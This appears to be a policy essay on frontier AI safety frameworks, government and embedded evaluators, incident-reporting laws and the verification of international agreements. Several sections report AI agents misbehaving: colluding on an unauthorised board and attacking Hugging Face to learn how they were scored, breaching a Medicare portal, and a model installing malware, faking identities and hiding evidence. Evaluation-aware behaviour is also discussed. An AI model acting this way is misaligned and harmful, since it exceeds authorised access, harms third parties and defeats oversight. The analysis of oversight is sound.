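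Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that did exist on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34% and Cohere 8%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best of its peers on each one would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The assessors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and disclose that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they graded.

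The latest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
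| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Published |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Never signed |
| xAI | F | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Never signed |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, not published |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, in which the institute graded eight companies. OpenAI has since dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. The panel has also gained a member, and two new indicators cover safety incidents and military work, so small changes in score mean little. Mistral and Z.ai still have no framework sixteen months after the deadline, which is much clearer evidence.

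The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. One indicator covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, because it lets people download its models and some safeguards don't work once anyone can modify a model. But a company that releases models this way can still publish a safety framework.

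### One easy item and one hard one

All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues studied earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a report. Companies would probably publish one even if they hadn't promised to, because they want customers to know what they are buying.

The same companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to stop employees from stealing a model's weights. Only Anthropic and Palantir get the point in the study's score table, but in its text only Anthropic does. This discrepancy also explains why the study gives the average score for the security of model weights as 17% in one place, where Palantir is counted as zero, and 23% in another, where it gets full marks.

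A zero on this item could mean that a company has no such programme, or that it keeps the programme secret so that a dishonest employee can't plan around it. If twelve of the sixteen companies had a programme but only two disclosed it, the study would count two, the same as if only two had one and both disclosed it. A point also doesn't show that the programme would catch anyone. To judge that, an assessor would need to see access logs and talk to the security staff, or perhaps stage a theft.

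Most of the promises that matter for secret models resemble the second item. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered.

Scores based on documents can be too low for a careful company that says little and too high for one that writes well but does little. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI had also set capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack in July 2025, and the final version, released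 in August, left them out, so someone who read only that version would not know they had existed.

A company can also lose marks for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised the delay. Companies that disclosed nothing may have had the same delay or a longer one.

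The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It records that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" their frameworks based on what the companies said. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders examine whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

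### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, to the public and called it an experimental version. It published a model card about three weeks later, but the six-page card contained little on dangerous capabilities. Google released a fuller account of its tests only at the end of April, after people had been using the model for a month.

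Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public releases. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments and how outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing risks. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

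The two sides mostly agreed on the dates but disagreed about whether an "experimental" model that anyone could use counted as released, and about how soon a report had to follow. Neither set of commitments answered these questions, so Google can argue that it broke no explicit term. But I think the critics were right about the purpose of the promise. A safety report is supposed to help people decide whether to rely on a model, and it can't do that for people who have already been using the model for a month.

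The campaigners could make this case because anyone could see that the document was missing. If Google had published a thin six-page document on the first day, their complaint would have been weaker, even though the public would have known no more about dangerous capabilities. Still, the pressure forced Google to disclose something useful, which was when the government testers got access.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

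Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Other developers adopted similar policies, and the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has much the same structure.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge. The company would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

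Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company gave several other reasons:

- Its tests could often no longer rule out a dangerous capability but couldn't establish one either, so crossing a threshold had not persuaded others of the danger as it had hoped.
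- Governments had been slower to act than it expected.
- The strongest security measures might be impossible for a company to put in place without help from the state.

The first argument describes the same problem the two rivals faced in the earlier calculation, where holding back makes sense only if the other side does too. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. Its pledge was somewhat credible because keeping it would have been expensive, and the company withdrew it when that expense began to look likely. One of the institute's reviewers judged that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

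OpenAI made its restraint depend on competitors before Anthropic did, in its April 2025 framework. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause commitments. To its credit, Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues complain that other companies have weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows signatories to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But its promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for companies with close competitors. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changing its policy, but it is hard to see how the new policy keeps that promise.

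The new condition is also much harder to check. The old one, adequate safeguards, depended on facts inside Anthropic, while a significant lead depends on the unreleased models of every serious competitor, which Anthropic can only estimate. If Anthropic declines to pause on the grounds that a rival is close behind, no outsider will be able to check whether that is true.

### Why did developers hold back in 2026?

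Some developers restricted releases or paused training in 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

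These decisions might show that developers now feel bound not to release a model they can't control. But the developers might also have feared lawsuits, bad publicity or the government. Anthropic, for example, took Fable 5 off the market in June because the US Commerce Department ordered it to, citing national security. The administration lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic's compliance with that order isn't evidence of whether it keeps voluntary promises.

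| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A norm | Developers stop over problems that outsiders don't know about, and include internal use | OpenAI's internal tests revealed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any order |
| Liability | Developers restrict what reaches customers but keep using it themselves | Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before and after its announcement; lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots multiplied |
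| Reputation | Developers stop after exposure, and say so publicly | OpenAI's August pause followed the public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack |
| Government pressure | Developers stop when officials insist and resume when they relent | The suspension of Fable 5 |

A company may withhold a model for several reasons. If its own tests reveal a fault, it has a moral reason not to release the model, but it also knows that a court may later read the test results. Concern for reputation is especially hard to separate from a norm, because a release can damage a company's reputation only if other people already expect better. A developer that withholds a model only to protect its reputation is still responding to a norm, but it has this reason only when others might find out about the fault.

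Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. Concern for reputation is a less likely reason if a developer decided to stop before outsiders knew of the problem, and fear of customers' lawsuits is less likely if it also stopped using the model internally. It would also help to know whether developers with no incident of their own tightened their controls, and whether a paused project resumed because someone had fixed the fault or because a competitor had released something better. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, but outsiders who don't know what changed between the two versions can't tell whether it had fixed the fault or was responding to a competitor.

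On the present evidence, I think there may be a weak norm against releasing a model that has failed its developer's own tests, but there is little sign of a norm against continuing to develop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each attached heavy conditions, under which several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the three has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

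### From promise to state law

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. American states have started to build a replacement based largely on the companies' own promises.

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may reward companies for promising less. But it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, which gives somebody a reason to compare the framework with what staff do.

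A large developer must send the state confidential summaries and explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use. It may redact what it publishes as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator in California could later compare the two versions, while a foreign government would see only the redacted one.

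A company can still weaken its promises under this law, provided it publishes any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully remove a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did. Companies can also keep their bolder promises in separate voluntary policies, outside the law's reach. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" to cover its legal duties in California and Europe. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's voluntary policy at the time was more comprehensive than this framework.

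Incident reporting shows more clearly what legislation adds. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California requires notification whatever a company's policy says. New York's RAISE Act, which broadly follows the Californian model, shortens the normal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Both laws count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

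- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke this.

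The first three events require actual harm, so most near misses would have to qualify under the fourth. The theft of a model's weights might not be reportable under the first if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been injured, would probably be reportable only if the models had also deceived their developer. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to provoke the deception.

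The institute lists Illinois's SB 315, along with the Californian and New York laws, as either in force or due to take effect. State officials who receive reports under such laws have no general duty to share them with other countries, even if the same model is on sale there.

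## How can outsiders learn enough about a model they cannot inspect?

A foreign government that wants to know what an American model can do has sources besides a state regulator's files, though someone else nearly always decides what those sources leave out. Companies publish safety reports, government institutes test some models before release, and a few independent evaluators now work inside the companies. Incidents reveal more facts, and scientific panels review whatever is public.

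| Channel | What goes in | Who sees the full version | What the public gets | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety report | The developer's tests and judgements | The developer | The report | The developer chooses the tests and the wording |
| Government testing institute | Models that developers submit | The institute and the developer | Selected results | The developer or its home government can stop access |
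| Network of institutes | Methods and joint test results | Member institutes | Guidance and joint reports | Membership gives no right to test a model |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and conversations with staff | The evaluator and the developer | Findings, with redactions | The developer picks the evaluator and sets the terms |
| Incident report | What a developer or victim noticed | Authorities and invited investigators | Whatever they release | Nobody reports what nobody noticed |
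| Scientific assessment | Mostly published research | Everyone | All of it | It can't cover what nobody has published |

### What a developer says about its own model

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described the model's tests and risks, ran to 244 pages. In some of its most useful passages, Anthropic admits weaknesses in its testing. Many of its most objective tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied increasingly on trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the process, staff also discovered oversights that could have led them to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how well they could monitor its reasoning. They judged the risk of the model acting against its developer's wishes to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

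A reader can learn a lot from this about how confident the company is, but can't check whether that confidence is justified. Anthropic says it gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, and used their results in its overall assessment. The passage doesn't name the groups, and a reader couldn't tell from the overall assessment if one of them had disagreed with the company.

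### Britain tests Mythos Preview

One government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published its own results. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI examines models from the leading developers but does not approve or ban them. It gives its findings to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and the public knows only part of the terms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company let British and American government testers try prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, and that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) AISI calls its April work on Mythos Preview "pre-deployment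 testing", and Anthropic says government organisations tested the model, so Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* is probably mistaken in stating that no independent technical authority had access before the announcement. But AISI's account of its testing omits when it received the model, how long it had it, and which safeguards were switched on.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. Each exercise tests only one skill, so AISI also built "ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, simulates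 a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI did not take this as proof that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

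In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The result on The Last Ones is weak evidence of a real improvement by itself, because if the two versions were equally able, chance would give the newer one at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. That completion came from a later version of a model that Anthropic had already announced, so a government that tracked only product launches would have missed it.

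AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the test's six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability.

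### What a third country could learn from the published part

Officials at Brazil's cyber agency who read both of AISI's posts would learn that a model could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody had given it a way in. They could also work out that failure in seven attempts out of ten should not reassure them much. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 30% chance each time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. AISI's advice to install security updates promptly, restrict access and keep proper logs applies equally in Brazil and Britain.

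The officials would not learn whether the model could get into a well-defended Brazilian bank, because the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) ranges had no security staff responding to attacks and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The two posts also cover only cyberattack. The officials couldn't repeat the tests without the model, but they could try similar ones on models they can obtain, because AISI has made its Inspect testing toolkit public and in June released more of the software behind its evaluations.

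So Brazil mostly gets a conclusion that it has to take on trust, as with the confidentiality systems that Carnegie and Carson studied. AISI has done much to earn that trust. It published the number of attempts, listed the ways in which its ranges were easier than real networks, and updated its assessment within weeks when a newer version did better. It has also published findings that embarrass developers. In a later test described by Eastern Eye, a Mythos model tried to install malicious software without being told to, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

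Even British politicians can find AISI hard to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director in September that the institute had left the committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members were away.

### When the developer stops sending models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' claims that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch and that comparable American organisations got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model at release. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the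 older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks.

Then, on 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed American official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, that is hard to reconcile with AISI having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier.

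By 12 October Britain had regained at least some of its access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that regaining access took weeks of talks with the US government and the companies. Some of the talks took place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

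If testing is meant to influence a release, outsiders can't make up for a missed test afterwards. Even this short interruption therefore matters, though it could be read as a dispute over who tests first. AISI's access also depends on both the developer and its home government, because a developer that wanted to cooperate might still have to refuse if its government asked it to. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require a test before a model went on sale in Britain, but it would do less about a model like Mythos 5.1, which a company may offer only to chosen partners.

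### Ten institutes comparing notes

AISI coordinates an international network of government bodies that do similar work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, after talks in San Diego in late 2025, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a greater focus on the science of testing.

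Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run joint tests to find out whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same model. In the first test, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard questions in mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. According to the network, each team recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that they could see how these choices affected the scores.

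A second exercise looked at whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

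Two honest institutes could publish very different results for the same model if they set different limits on how many tokens (fragments of text) it can use. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, but only 2.5 million for each of its shorter tasks, and found that models kept improving as the limit rose. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES (2026) presents such evaluators as crucial if businesses and governments are to adopt advanced AI with confidence.

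Member institutes also disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about what to publish. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous biological or cyber material and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Some of this secrecy also keeps tests valid, because if an institute publishes its questions, developers may train later models on them, which would make the scores meaningless.

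The network's joint testing has not given members access to secret models. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so any member could have downloaded it without Meta's permission. Each institute still has to negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models, and the confidentiality terms it accepts may prevent it from sharing its findings with the others. Membership gives Kenya better methods and colleagues to consult, but probably not much information about Mythos 5.1. The signatories in Paris recognised that the network could make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions" (in the version published by the Government of the Netherlands), but they gave it no power to obtain results from anyone. The United States, itself a member, reportedly asked companies to make another member wait.

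### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough:

- Some of the worst failures could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release.
- The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warnings, which a test of the model can't reveal.
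- A model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than usual.

Apollo has an interest in the matter because it wants to do this kind of work and OpenAI has since hired it to do so. The argument is still sound, and the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

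Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the model's neural network. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

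| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who decides on publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public | None named |
| Third | About what an employee sees | Much as at the second level | METR |

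Outsiders can usually judge a model without knowing the architectural details needed to copy it. But sometimes evaluators need information that would also help someone copy the model. Suppose a developer changed its design so that a model did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it down. Evaluators who rely on reading that reasoning would need to know about the change, but the design might be what the company most wants to protect. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that such overlaps had led to disputes.

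OpenAI took longer and appears to have promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had met its commitments under the White House accord, the promise OpenAI mentioned. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still provide the access Altman pledged. Two months after the pledges, OpenAI had begun to carry them out, and the other company had done so with one team.

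### Who pays, and who can cut the evaluators off?

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may not strictly be "dependent", but it has a commercial reason not to upset a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this job.

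Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money. These evaluators wouldn't need the company's funding, but they could still fear losing access, especially if their reputations depend on seeing inside the leading companies. Companies choose which evaluators to admit, and no law obliges them to renew an arrangement.

Evaluators have gained most in control over publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed, so readers know that something is missing and that someone who has seen it thinks it should be included. Under the Paris Declaration,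 by contrast, a developer can withhold a finding without disclosing that it exists. METR also wants to interview staff privately and publish promptly. Late publication could do nearly as much harm as a veto, because a finding about an unreleased model is much less useful once the company has moved on to the next one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR later investigated and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

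Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. No reporting rule aimed at developers could have produced an earlier warning, because for at least a week after the attack the developer didn't know it had anything to report. The victim noticed first, and other companies could have used its disclosure to look for the same signs in their own systems before anybody knew who was responsible.

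OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate. All three published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents. The outside work changed the public account of what the agents were trying to do. Tom's Guide, like much of the press, had described them as trying to cheat on a test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. A developer could deal with theft by securing the answers, but that would do little to stop agents that will break into another company to find out how they are being scored.

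METR needed records of what the agents had written to reach such a conclusion, and only OpenAI could supply them. No testing institute could have found the problem by examining only the finished model, which supports Apollo's argument. But OpenAI invited METR and Redwood after the attack was public, when it had a strong reason to show that it was taking the matter seriously. A company is less likely to invite investigators when nobody outside knows about an incident.

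The reports reached people whose only other source was the newspapers. On 4 September, a committee of British MPs wrote to Narayan asking for an update on AI safety. Their letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), introduced the incident with "as has been widely reported". Although Britain has one of the best-equipped testing institutes in the world, its legislators cited press coverage of an American company's disclosure.

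### The Medicare portal

In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained information it was not authorized to see. The Australian government learned of this only in September.

Hugging Face had noticed its intruder within days, but here the system's owner apparently did not, so learning of the incident depended on the developer. A delay this long can arise because a developer fails to notice what its agent has done, or because it notices and says nothing. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, and a legal deadline for reporting would fix the second. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does nothing about slow discovery, and may even reward a company for not looking hard. One answer would be to require companies to keep records of what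 their agents do on outside systems and to check those records at fixed intervals.

Who receives the report also matters. Under the Californian law, a developer notifies Californian officials, who can't secure an Australian health database or tell Australian patients what has happened. The obvious recipients are the affected system's owner and the owner's government. The British and Australian institutes had agreed in May to share research findings and good practice in testing, but that arrangement was not for urgent warnings. Membership of NAAIMES would not have helped either, because it works on measurement methods.

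A useful first notice could give the address of the system, the time of the intrusion, the data the agent reached and a person to call, without revealing anything about the model. The developer could withhold the weights, training methods and even the model's name until later. Protecting trade secrets therefore can't justify a delay of months, although a few days' silence may be reasonable while engineers fix the vulnerability.

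The case has had some effect abroad. Narayan referred to it in his October speech when he said Britain would draw up procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected.

### What scientists can establish from the outside

Two international scientific efforts try to describe the overall state of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control.

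Both panels mainly assess other people's research. They have no right to enter a company or demand a model, but they can do some things that a single institute can't. They can compare separate lines of evidence. For example, AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which is close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's data on general software work. The agreement makes it less likely that either trend comes from an odd choice of tasks, though both rely on similar methods and many of the same models. The panels can also tell governments which claims are well supported and which depend on a company's word. And a government that distrusts both the US government and the companies may accept a conclusion that scientists from its own region helped to write.

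Outsiders can't establish what an unreleased model can do or whether a company followed its own rules. The evidence they see is also skewed, because developers are more likely to publish results they are happy with. Scientists need the owner's cooperation to measure a secret model's abilities, whereas climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's cooperation.

Combined results from many models could narrow the gap. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than thirty systems, including some that were not publicly available at the time. A panel can use such trends without seeing the confidential results behind them. But trends are less useful when capabilities jump suddenly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's earlier trend had implied.

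The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, seems to have recognised the problem. Asianet Newsable reported that when he welcomed the panel's first brief, he encouraged outside experts, "including from frontier AI labs & safety institutes", to engage with it. Developers may be willing to explain published work to the panel, but they are unlikely to show it anything secret until it has rules to protect confidential evidence, like those of the war-crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia.

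## Can rivals verify an agreement without exposing their models?

Anthropic let METR work inside the company, and Britain regained its access to new models by talking to an ally. A Chinese official checking an American company could expect neither kind of cooperation, nor could an American official checking a Chinese one. Verification means evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping an agreement, and between rivals it must work without goodwill. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the evidence must also not reveal so much that the side being checked would prefer no agreement.

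Two long surveys examine how such verification might work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers have since proposed halting progress towards superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper published before formal peer review. Both assume that the possible cheat is a wealthy state.

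### What would a rival check?

An agreement might cover the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It might also cover what computing power is being used for at a given time, such as training a new model, running a finished one (called inference) or forecasting the weather. Other possible subjects are the safeguards a developer keeps in place and the tests it performs. For tests, a rival would want to know that the developer ran them on the real model and reported the true results.

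Safeguards are harder to verify. If developers have agreed to block requests for help with weapons, for example, a rival would have to know where every copy of the model is running and confirm that the filter is on for each one.

Baker and colleagues reduce these problems to four questions:

- Did the developer really do what it declared?
- Did the declared work follow the rules?
- Are the declared chips also doing undeclared work?
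- Are there undeclared chips somewhere else?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so an agreement is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would detect a violation of any of the first three kinds 90% of the time, but hidden chips only 30% of the time. A calculating cheat would therefore hide chips and face a 30% chance of detection. A whistleblower programme that independently exposed half of all hidden clusters would raise that chance to 65% (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), while perfecting the other three checks would not raise it.

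Some agreements need fewer checks. A company can prove it tested a particular model by answering the first two questions, but it must answer all four to prove that it has no stronger model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This spares universities and small firms, but it leaves out a dangerous model run on a few machines.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

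Verification would probably start with declarations, in which each side lists its large data centres and the AI chips in them. Baker and colleagues consider such a list less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Chips are convenient to count because so few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track, since Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are.

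Satellites can detect the construction of data centres and power plants without anyone's permission, but they are unlikely to show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings.

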